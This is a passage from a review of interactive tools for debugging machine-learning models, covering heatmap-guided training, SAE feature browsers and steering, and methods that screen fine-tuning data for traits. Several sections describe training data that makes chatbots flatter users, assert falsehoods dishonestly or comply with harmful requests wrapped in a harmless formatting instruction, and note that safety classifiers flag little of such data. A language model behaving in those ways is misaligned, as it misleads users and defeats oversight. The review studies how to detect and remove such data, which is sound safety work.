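The first term is the ordinary penalty for predicting something other than the label Y on image X. In the second, ξ is the method that produces the heatmap for model f, Ẽ is the region a person has marked, and L_exp grows as the heatmap and the marked region diverge. At each training step, the program computes the heatmap with the current weights, compares it with the marked region and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. λ sets how much the heatmap counts relative to the prediction.

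Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, built an interface around this idea. They first interviewed five practitioners for an average of 54 minutes each. The practitioners used heatmaps but found it exhausting to look for patterns in them, and could not tell whether a few odd heatmaps were noise or a real fault. One had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could check only the major ones. Another said the heatmaps for his model's mistakes were plainly unreasonable and gave him no idea what to do next.

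DeepFuse does much of this work automatically. It computes a GradCAM heatmap for every image, and a separate object detector identifies what is in the highlighted area from a list of 80 everyday object types. The user says which types are relevant. DeepFuse then sorts the heatmaps into reasonable and unreasonable ones, and the user can overrule its choices. For each unreasonable heatmap, it proposes an outline of the relevant object, which the user accepts or redraws. Fine-tuning then minimises the prediction loss and the heatmap loss together, using RES-G, a method designed to allow for imprecise or incomplete outlines. Fine-tuning takes at least a few hours, so users can't see the model change as they draw.

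Twelve developers of image models, six from industry and six from universities, tested DeepFuse on a classifier that labels people in photographs as men or women. The researchers had planted a fault in the classifier by adding a green star to the corner of a third of the training photographs of men and to none of the photographs of women. The stars appeared only on women in the test images and in the validation images, which participants inspected and marked. On the first day, participants spent about 25 minutes giving feedback on 500 images, and on the second they examined the retrained model.

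| Model | Test accuracy | Heatmaps rated reasonable | Overlap with the person (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 51.8% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned without marks | 79.0% | 79.4% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned with marks (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% | 0.39 |

The middle row is the fair comparison. Of the 35 points gained in accuracy, about 31 came from fine-tuning without any marks and about 4 from the marks. Fine-tuning alone probably helped so much because it used the validation images, where the stars followed the same pattern as in the test set. A model could do well by learning the opposite rule, that a star means a woman. That rule alone would apparently score 100% on this test set, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model stopped using the star. A test with stars on random photographs would have shown whether it did.

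Sun and colleagues report a very small p-value for the gain from the marks. However, the model without marks seems to have been a single model whose score they entered 12 times. The data support only the claim that all 12 models trained with marks beat that one model. They also did not train a model on the automatic outlines alone, so it is unclear how much the people added to the object detector.

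Participants rated the tool 6.19 out of 7 on questions about its usefulness and 5.94 when comparing it with their current practice, although two considered their own methods more effective at improving a model. Six worried that where a model "should" look is partly subjective. All the participants noticed the star's effect, but they knew that the study was about misleading context, so this gives little evidence about whether people would find faults that nobody has mentioned.

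### CRAYON: answering yes or no

Drawing outlines for thousands of images is slow. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, replace the outline with a single yes-no question, such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Their method, CRAYON, uses the answers in two ways.

The first adjusts the heatmaps. Let M be the original model's GradCAM heatmap for an image and M′ the heatmap of the model during fine-tuning, both scaled so that the hottest cell is 1. The penalty depends on the answer:

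yes: Σ M′(1 − M)

no: Σ M′M

For images that received a yes, CRAYON penalizes heat wherever the original heatmap was cool, so the model should keep relying on the same regions. For images that received a no, it penalizes heat wherever the original was hot. It averages each penalty over its images, weights the two averages by α and β, and adds them to the prediction loss.

The invented grid from the previous section, with one bird cell and three water cells, shows the effect. The classifier that relied on water had heat of 1 on the bird and 3 on each water cell, which scales to 1/3, 1, 1 and 1. If a person answers no and the heatmap stays the same, the penalty is 1/9 + 3 = 3.11. The penalty drops to 1/3 + 3/7 = 0.76 if the heatmap changes to that of the second classifier, with 1 on the bird and 1/7 on each water cell. But a "no" doesn't specify where the heat should be instead. On a real photograph,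 moving the heat to an empty patch of sky would reduce the penalty just as well.

CRAYON's second method deletes neurons, which is Lee and colleagues' term for the channels of the ResNet50's last grid. For each neuron, they crop the three image patches that activate it most and ask people whether each patch shows the relevant thing. If most answers are no, they delete the neuron. Afterwards they retrain only the final layer. This is permanent suppression, like switching off CLIP's attention heads, except that people choose the units by looking at pictures instead of researchers testing the effect of each removal. Three patches are little evidence for judging a neuron, since a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The deletions were also drastic, with a smile classifier losing 1,871 of its 2,048 neurons.

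The answers came from 5,893 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people judged each heatmap, and CRAYON ignored images on which they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared CRAYON with 12 other methods on three datasets: Waterbirds, a version of CelebA, and ImageNet-9 tested with randomly swapped backgrounds. In the CelebA version, nearly all the black-haired people smile and nearly all the blond people don't, so a smile classifier learns to use hair colour. The first two columns give worst-group accuracy.

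| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, smiles | ImageNet-9, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.35% | 32.60% | 78.27% |
| Longer ordinary training | 22.49% | 37.82% | 77.86% |
| CRAYON, heatmaps | 72.31% | 83.29% | 80.85% |
| CRAYON, deleted neurons | 68.97% | 69.51% | 78.61% |
| CRAYON, both | 76.04% | 84.38% | 81.66% |
| Best of seven methods without annotation | 61.65% | 64.98% | 79.91% |
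| Best of five methods with outlines or boxes | 66.36% | 42.16% | 80.82% |

The results on the first two datasets are strong, and the second row shows that extra training does not explain them. Deleting neurons helped least on ImageNet-9, which has nine classes, because a neuron that is irrelevant to one class may matter for another.

The last row calls for some caution because the five rival methods used masks supplied with the datasets, not outlines drawn by people for this purpose. CelebA has no masks, so the team generated regions around the eyes and mouth. Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage for the rivals, but the rivals' poor scores on CelebA may partly reflect those regions. The table also omits DeepFuse's training method. Lee and colleagues tried the RES framework it comes from, but gave up when a single training step had not finished after three hours.

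### What an answer costs and what it adds

The yes-or-no answers did better than outlines, even though a yes or no carries at most one bit of information and an outline on a 7-by-7 grid could carry up to 49. This is probably because a yes approves a complete heatmap, with all its gradations, that the model has already produced. With only the yes penalty, CRAYON reached 67.38% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 46.57% with only the no penalty and 72.31% with both. This fits the idea that a yes is more informative than a no, although Lee and colleagues also gave the yes penalty 50 times the weight. The method may work less well for a model whose heatmaps almost never highlight the right place, because it would get few yeses and CRAYON would have to rely on the less informative noes.

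Judging 500 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, which took 1,000 answers, raised worst-group accuracy from 28.35% to 69.69%. The other 8,590 answers added less than three percentage points. SLIM did better on Waterbirds with far fewer judged images, but it started from a much better classifier, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Outlines need not take long to make. DeepFuse's participants spent about three seconds per image, because the software had already sorted the heatmaps and suggested the outlines. This depends on an object detector trained on the subject, so one trained on 80 everyday objects would not help with skin lesions. Outlines also need not always be precise. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained models with bounding boxes that were deliberately too large. The heatmaps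 hardly suffered when the loss only discouraged heat outside the box, but they got markedly worse when it also encouraged even heat inside the box.

Answers collected for one model can also help correct another. Lee and colleagues used the heatmaps and answers from the ResNet50 to fine-tune ConvNeXt, a newer type of network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.23% to 76.73% on Waterbirds and from 26.76% to 49.50% on CelebA. Practitioners can thus reuse the feedback for the next model, as they would curated data. EluciDebug's word edits would be harder to transfer because they are settings of one kind of classifier.

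### A better heatmap may not mean a better model

The main objection to training on heatmaps is that a model may learn to produce the right heatmap while still relying on the wrong thing. This could happen in at least two ways. Some heatmaps show the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, and that slope is zero where the score has levelled off, even if the score depends on the pixel. Penalising slopes outside the marked region encourages this levelling off. In GradCAM, each cell draws on so much of the photograph that the earlier layers could carry information about the water into the bird's cell. The heatmap would then highlight the bird even though the answer still depended on the water.

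Dembinsky and colleagues tested how far a network's heatmaps can differ from its behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained networks with several kinds of guidance, all based on exact outlines of the clothing. Two kinds penalised the heatmap, as DeepFuse does. Another added training images with everything except the clothing removed. For the test, they assigned the shortcuts at random.

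Penalising the heatmap increased the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the masked images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but had a smaller effect on the heatmaps. The heatmaps improved most clearly when they were produced by methods closely related to the one used in training. Methods that work differently, such as covering parts of the image and rerunning the model, showed smaller and less consistent changes. This is what one would expect if training had changed the heatmap more than the model.

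The best answer to the objection is to check behaviour without heatmaps. Dembinsky and colleagues did this by giving the networks only the clothing, then only the shortcut, and comparing their accuracy on each. After training on masked images, the networks relied more on the clothing and less on the corner square. They also relied less on the background when it was strongly linked to the label. The colour cast was harder to deal with because it also covers the clothing, so no mask can remove it. The red tint in the skin-cancer photographs is the same kind of fault.

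CRAYON does well on a test of this sort. A bird classifier that relies on the background gets waterbirds on land wrong, whatever its heatmaps look like, so a rise in worst-group accuracy from 28% to 72% means that the model came to depend less on the background. The DeepFuse study has no comparable evidence, because a model could score well on its accuracy test by using the star, and its other two measures came from the heatmaps that the training had adjusted.

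It is not clear why CRAYON gained so much from heatmaps when Dembinsky and colleagues gained so little. They penalised pixel slopes instead of GradCAM heatmaps, used a small network trained from scratch for their main results, and averaged over settings in which the shortcut was weak and left little to correct. CRAYON also trains the model to match its own approved heatmaps, whereas they trained theirs to match an outline. Running CRAYON's loss on their images, with the clothing-only and shortcut-only tests, would show which of these differences matters. Their results suggest that a practitioner who already has outlines would do better to use them to alter the training images, much as AttributionScanner does with noise.

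## Finding errors and screening training data in text models: SAEfarer and persona vectors

EluciDebug could show its whole calculation because its classifier multiplied one probability per word. Most text classifiers today are neural language models, which have no list of word weights to display or edit. A tool called SAEfarer instead uses SAE features to look for patterns in a classifier's errors. Other researchers examine the training data and try to estimate, before any training, which examples will make a model behave worse.

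### How SAEfarer ranks features

Capital One's *SAEfarer* presented an open-source prototype in 2025, and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a later version. Its example is a small language model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The model reads an article as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the chosen layer, each token has 768 activations, and the SAE rewrites these using 6,144 features, of which at most 8 can be active for any one token. An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does.

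For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts them by predicted and true label. The user picks a predicted label p and a true label t, and the tool sorts the features by

score = (activating articles with prediction p and true label t) / (all activating articles)

Selecting Business as the predicted label and Sci/Tech as the true label shows the features most associated with mistaking technology news for business news. The wildcard "Any" accepts every label, and the wildcard "Different" accepts every label that differs from the other selection. Combining the two gives the overall error rate among the articles that activate a feature.

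The interface is a three-tab widget for Jupyter, a notebook program for writing and running code. The Overview tab shows the classifier's overall error rate, its confusion matrix and a histogram of how often the features activate. The Feature Table tab, where users rank and filter features, has one row per feature, with its error rate, the share of articles that activate it and a sample of text. The Feature Detail tab shows more snippets for a single feature, its confusion matrix, and a plot of how the predicted probability of each class changes with activation strength. Users can also type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

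In the main example, a feature activates on sports statistics. The classifier labels nearly all of these articles correctly, and gives Sports a high probability even when the feature activates only weakly. Another feature is associated with Sci/Tech articles that the classifier mislabels as Business. Others respond to hostages, Nintendo consoles or the first number in a match score.

These descriptions fit a feature's strongest activations better than its weak ones. One feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also responds weakly to an article in which somebody "shuttled" between places. The ranking ignores activation strength, so it treats that article the same as one about the Space Shuttle.

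### A high error rate may only mean a hard topic

Suppose a classifier makes 750 errors on 10,000 articles, and a feature that seems to represent product launches is active on 1,000 of the articles. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Articles | Errors when the feature is active | Errors when it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| About technology companies | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
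| About anything else | 10 of 200 (5%) | 440 of 8,800 (5%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 500 of 9,000 (5.6%) |

In the bottom row, the classifier is wrong more than four times as often when the feature is active, but the other rows show no difference. The feature is active on most articles about technology companies, which are hard to classify because they could reasonably be Business or Sci/Tech, so suppressing the feature might well change nothing.

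SAEfarer shows the first percentage in the bottom row directly. A user can calculate the second as (e − r·e₁)/(1 − r), where e is the overall error rate, e₁ is the feature's error rate and r is its activation rate. The upper rows are harder to get because nobody has labelled which articles are about technology companies. Even if a gap remained within that topic, a narrower topic could explain it. Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings show correlation, not causation.

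Another problem with ranking thousands of features is that some can have high error rates by chance. Suppose a feature is active on only 10 articles and has nothing to do with errors. If the classifier's overall error rate is 7.5%, the chance that it gets at least three of those articles wrong is about 3.4%. Among 1,000 such features, about 34 would have an error rate of 30% or more. The table shows how often each feature activates, so a careful user can discount the rare ones.

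SAEfarer lets users inspect, rank and filter features and try out sentences. It has no control for switching a feature off and rerunning the classifier, which would directly test the feature's effect. Users must also write their own code to remove or relabel articles and retrain the classifier, although the notebook is a convenient place to do so.

Kerrigan and colleagues ran a pilot in which five Ph.D. students who work on interpretability or explainability each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. The students rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, and the study collected mostly their opinions. Some looked at features with high error rates and thought the classifier's confusion was understandable, but they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong, because the tool shows only a few words around each activation. Some also found that test sentences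 did not reproduce a feature's behaviour. This is partly because an activation depends on the rest of the article, which the snippet leaves out.

### Screening data with a trait direction

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a new dataset can change its character, for instance by making it flatter its users or invent facts. With chatbots, such changes are more often the worry than wrong labels, which are the errors a classifier makes. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, introduced a way to screen training data for these effects.

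It starts by finding a direction in the model's activations for each trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises the recipe. Another language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid", and forty questions, half of which serve to extract the direction and half to evaluate it. The model under study answers each extraction question ten times under each instruction, which makes 1,000 answers on each side. A judge, also a language model, discards the answers that don't match their instruction. The direction is then a difference of two averages:

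v = mean activation over trait answers − mean activation over opposite answers

Each answer's activation is an average over its tokens at one layer. Unlike an SAE feature, this direction has a name from the start, because someone chose the trait first. The directions also seem fairly durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions taken from a model's early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished chatbot.

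To score a training example, the method compares the response in the dataset with the one the model would have given anyway. For n examples with prompts xᵢ, training responses yᵢ and the model's own responses yᵢ′, the projection difference is

ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v̂

Here a is the average activation over a response, and v̂ is the trait direction scaled to length 1, so the product measures how far along the direction the two responses differ. The average scores a whole dataset, and the term for a single example scores that example. Two invented examples for flattery show why the subtraction matters:

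| Prompt | Training response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a courtier's speech to a vain king | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Should I bet my savings on one share? | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The speech has the higher raw score, but training on it should change the model little, because the model would have written something just as flattering. The advice on savings is milder but teaches the model something new. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to answer every prompt in the dataset.

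The evidence for this comes from fine-tuning two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on many small datasets, some of them deliberately bad. A language-model judge then scored each trait from 0 to 100. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which uses the same evaluation, describes it as 20 open-ended questions with 10 responses each. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's direction correlated with its score for that trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Using the direction for a different trait gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so some of the signal is probably a general drift towards bad behaviour. This shift can only be measured after training, but the projection difference is available beforehand and also correlated strongly with the trait scores.

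The team also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the examples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random examples. This held even after a language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait, so the projection difference caught examples that this screening missed. A practitioner would remove the flagged examples rather than train on them, and the experiment does not show how much removing them improves a large dataset.

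### Removing the flagged examples and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran that experiment on OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with published training data. In the last stage of training, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response to prefer and one to avoid. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

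They found this with a heatmap of similarities between test prompts and training pairs, which places similar rows and columns next to each other. One block linked harmful prompts to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the other refused. They then used 150 prompts to compute a direction for the behaviour, and ranked all the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses aligned with it. After removing the top-ranked pairs, they repeated the DPO stage and counted harmful responses to 120 test prompts.

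The table compares this with three other ways of choosing pairs. The gradient method estimates each pair's influence on the weights, and the judge is a language model that rates how toxic each response is. When no pairs were removed, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| How the pairs were chosen | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | none |
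| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |

Removing flagged pairs clearly worked here, and it barely changed scores on mathematics and instruction following. The evidence that activations work better than a judge is weaker. Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge, fewer than 1% of the total, gave most of the benefit. The activation direction did worse at that point and better only with more removals, by 0.6 percentage points at 12,000 pairs and 0.75 at 30,000. The three random removals differ from one another by up to 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs.

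The $30 also excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri report generating 8,000 candidates, each with and without the formatting instruction, and collecting 100 responses to each version from each of two versions of the model. Another language model rated all 3.2 million responses.

Relabelling worked even better than removal. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful rate to 1.66%. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, but swapping random pairs lowered it to 68.5%, so the loss seems to come from swapping so many labels, regardless of which pairs they were in.

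### Where screening fails

Persona vectors can miss an important difference between training datasets. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on false statements and found that it could then misbehave on unrelated questions. For 12 facts about recent events, they made two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. For one, they told the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so only ordinary questions and answers remained.

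The first dataset caused more misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 facts. Both datasets scored higher than matched true data along the trait directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. So the method detected the falsehood but did not show which dataset would do more harm. Screening the text did even worse. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%, though both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Trait directions also don't help find a trait that nobody thought to look for.

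A language model can do better if it reads the dataset as a whole. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked language models to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, where 0.5 is chance. A system that combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with a few simple statistics reached 0.80.

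Its use for data curation is less certain. The team removed flagged conversations from a sample of UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice tests, fine-tuning added less misbehaviour to these models than to models trained on the full sample, but the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of conversations at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

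### Looking for an interface that connects the steps

SAEfarer's display doesn't let users change the data, and *Persona Vectors* scores each training example but has no display built around the scores. A practitioner would need to see the flagged examples, remove or relabel some, retrain and check the result. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a review of visual analytics systems, similarly recommends that tools show which training examples do the most harm, so that people can remove or relabel them.

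The closest match so far is the interactive viewer in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which uses SAE features to show what a preference dataset rewards. For each pair of responses, it computes how much more active each group of features is on the preferred response. It then compares the average difference inside a cluster of similar examples with the average outside it, because preferred responses may activate more features everywhere, for example if they are longer. The viewer shows a map of the clusters, a generated description of each, sample prompts and a ranked list of the strongest links between clusters and feature groups. Users can then tell whether a dataset rewards refusing only dangerous requests or harmless ones too.

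To check the predictions, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and measured which groups of features became more or less common in the model's responses. The viewer's dataset-wide predictions closely matched the changes (R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² of 0.58), partly because some of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The viewer also showed that parts of Dolci reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer of them.

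Acting on these findings was harder. Bhalla and colleagues compared removing data with several ways of changing the training, such as subtracting a feature's score from the reward. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Although removing data can stop a model from learning something, it cannot strengthen a behaviour that the remaining data barely teaches.

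Interventions on one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced other kinds too. SAE features were more selective than the alternatives but had a smaller effect on the targeted formatting. For four undesirable behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best intervention reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links. Removing examples of questionable fan fiction did not stop training from encouraging it, probably because an earlier training stage had used many more such examples. A practitioner who sees only the latest dataset could remove every flagged example and still find the behaviour in the retrained model.

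The researchers who built the viewer also decided what to act on in these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what another practitioner would achieve with it. Some evidence suggests that human judgement helps at this step. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of curating preference data for a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. Curation by a language model alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and adding human curation brought the gain to 2.3. The language model did 0.9 points better when it could consult similar examples that people had already judged.

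## Searching a language model for a concept and testing it: ConceptViz

While SAEfarer suits people who start from a classifier's errors, ConceptViz is a search tool for people who start from a concept. Someone might use it to find the features a model uses for plants or negative emotions before trying to change how the model writes about them. Li and colleagues built it at Zhejiang University. It covers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, with one SAE of 16,384 features per layer. The total of 425,984 features is far too many to browse.

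ConceptViz takes a short description of each feature from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. GPT-4o-mini generated these descriptions from the passages that activate each feature most strongly. The search depends on them from the first step, but nobody checked them all by hand.

### From a query to a layer

In the main example, an expert types "plant". ConceptViz uses an OpenAI text-embedding model to turn the query and every description into lists of 3,072 numbers, then compares the query with each description by cosine similarity. GPT-4o suggests a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". A chart shows that this version has more close matches, so the expert adopts it. The longer query may match better partly because its phrasing is similar to that of the descriptions.

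Next, the expert needs to choose a layer. ConceptViz finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 descriptions closest to the query across all layers. For each of these lists, it ranks the SAEs by how many entries they contributed, and then it averages the ranks:

AvgRank = (rank in top 10 + rank in top 100 + rank in top 1,000) / 3

An invented example with only three SAEs:

| SAE | Entries in top 10 | Entries in top 100 | Entries in top 1,000 | AvgRank |
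|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5 (1st) | 30 (2nd) | 400 (1st) | 1.33 |
| Layer 11 | 3 (2nd) | 45 (1st) | 350 (2nd) | 1.67 |
| Layer 20 | 2 (3rd) | 25 (3rd) | 250 (3rd) | 3 |

This score favours layers with many features on the topic. A layer with one excellent plant feature would rank below a layer with twenty features that each cover a fragment of the topic, even though the single feature would be easier to steer. The top-10 rank is also coarse, because ten entries can come from at most ten SAEs, which leaves at least 16 of the 26 tied at zero. For "plant", the close matches were mostly in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4.

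### The map, the matrix and the factory

The expert then sees a map of the layer's features. It uses UMAP, like the map in AttributionScanner, and groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters depending on the zoom level. A red pin marks the query. The expert zooms in on an environmental cluster and opens feature 983, whose description is "references to plants and plant-related topics".

A detail panel offers two checks on this description. One, which doesn't use the description, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that Gemma uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. The top-scoring words are roughly the ones the feature makes the model more likely to write. For feature 983, they were forms of "plant", such as "plants" and "planted".

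The other check is the activation-similarity matrix, which plots a sample of text passages. ConceptViz ranks the passages by the feature's strongest activation in each, and again by the similarity between each passage's embedding and the description's. If the description fits, the two rankings agree and the passages lie near the diagonal. A passage in the upper left activates the feature strongly but doesn't resemble the description, so the description may be incomplete. A passage in the lower right resembles the description but barely activates the feature, which suggests that the description is too broad.

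For feature 983, one point had high activation but low similarity. The expert opened the passage and found that "plant" meant a factory. The feature's description covered only botanical associations, but the expert concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant" and also has those associations.

Three invented sentences show what it would take to settle the question:

| Sentence | If the feature responds to the topic | If it responds to the word |
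|---|---|---|
| The plant needs water twice a week. | Active | Active |
| The plant laid off 200 workers. | Inactive | Active |
| Ferns and moss covered the bank. | Active | Inactive |

The factory passage is like the second sentence. The expert then entered text containing the word "plant", and the activations fitted the new interpretation. However, Li and colleagues don't describe a test like the third sentence, which mentions vegetation without using the word. The difference matters for acting on the feature, because if it responds only to the word, suppressing it to stop a model from discussing botany could still let the model discuss ferns and could disrupt sentences about factories.

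The matrix also has a weakness in its measure of similarity, which Li and colleagues adapted from a scoring method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). That paper compared several automatic scores with human ratings of descriptions. The embedding score had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings, while a method in which a language model judges whether the right words are marked in a passage reached 0.69. The embedding score probably did worse because an embedding summarises a whole passage, while a feature may respond to a single word in it. A point far from the diagonal is therefore a good reason to read the passage, but the description may still be accurate.

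### Steering at several strengths

The last stage is steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations. ConceptViz generates outputs at several strengths and shows them side by side. The expert used the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". At high strength, the continuations were about plants. Without steering, they were still about the garden but mentioned fewer plants. When the feature was suppressed, they shifted towards the environment and feelings.

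This is some evidence that the feature affects writing about plants, but it doesn't help with the factory question, because a garden already suggests the botanical meaning. A prompt about heavy industry would have been more informative. If amplifying the feature then produced flower beds, that would indicate that it promotes the botanical meaning, while more factories would indicate that it promotes the word.

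Showing several strengths at once is a good design choice, because someone who tries only one can easily miss changes in the model's behavior. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied features whose strongest examples were disclaimers that a chatbot is an AI. Without steering, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the disclaimer feature reduced this to 0%, the opposite of what the label suggests. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In a cleaner case, suppressing a similar feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2b made the model speak as a collective "we".

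Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also recommend steering in a random direction, with an equally large effect on the activations, as a comparison. In their experiments, random directions damaged unrelated tasks less than the features did, but still reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third. Li and colleagues compare steered outputs only with unsteered ones, so steering equally strongly in a random direction could also have caused the drift towards feelings in the garden example.

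### Ratings from 12 students

The user study had 12 participants, all undergraduate or master's students in computer science from a local university. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had experience with explainability. Each received $20. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes in a guided task to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes on an open task, in which they chose a subject such as food or history and tried to find and validate at least one meaningful feature. They spent another 20 minutes on a questionnaire and an interview.

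The questionnaire used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements and omits options 1 and 2, which nobody chose.

| Statement | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query view helps me refine queries | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.50 |
| The layer ranking helps me find relevant SAEs | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4.58 |
| The map helps me understand how features are distributed | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4.50 |
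| The detail view helps me understand what features mean | 0 | 7 | 5 | 4.42 |
| The input view helps me check features against concepts | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.42 |
| The steering view lets me observe a feature's causal impact | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4.58 |
| The workflow supports analysis from discovery to validation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4.67 |
| The system is easy to learn | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.33 |
| The system is easy to use | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4.58 |
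| I will use the system again | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4.67 |

The students liked the tool, but we can't tell much from their ratings about which parts work best. Summed over all 12 people, the ratings for the highest-rated and lowest-rated views differ by only two points. The study also didn't compare the tool with another one. Neuronpedia would have been an obvious choice, and the students might have rated it just as highly.

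Eleven of the 12 students agreed that the steering view let them observe a feature's effect on the output, and its rating was 4.58. One student called it the best-designed part of the system, while another noted that it sometimes takes several attempts to learn anything useful. The rating doesn't show that the students interpreted the effects correctly. Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", whether they chose the same ones, or how long they took. A simple objective test would have been to ask each student to predict which of 20 new sentences would activate their chosen feature, then run the model to check.

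The study is even weaker evidence about acting on a model, because the students had nothing to fix. They used steering to check what a feature meant, whereas an engineer debugging a model would use it to correct an error. The ratings don't show whether the students could have chosen a feature that solves a problem, or noticed if suppressing it made other outputs worse. Li and colleagues mention that all the participants already knew about SAEs and that the guided task may not resemble real research.

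### Two browsers without steering

Two newer tools focus on finding features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, which starts from a prepared list of concepts instead of a single query. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For each concept, the tool retrieves the Gemma-2-2b features whose descriptions have a similarity to it above 0.5, a threshold that users can change. It shows these features on a UMAP map and as a network. To build the network, it covers the features with overlapping balls in the original high-dimensional space, draws each ball as a node and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. This preserves some neighbour relations that a flat map distorts.

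Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe Concept Explorer in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. Its map shows 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, at several levels of detail. Users start with a few representative features, select a region and open a more detailed map of the features it represents. This helps them find rare features, such as one for dashes and list markers within a large punctuation cluster.

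Neither the Concept Explorer paper nor the SAE Semantic Explorer paper describes a way to intervene on the model with its tool. Users of Concept Explorer can annotate, merge and re-map regions, but these actions don't change the language model. SAE Semantic Explorer links each feature to its Neuronpedia page, and its developers mention intervention only as a possible future use. Both papers offer worked examples by the developers but no user study, so the evidence for ConceptViz, though thin, is the strongest of the three.

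### When the description is wrong

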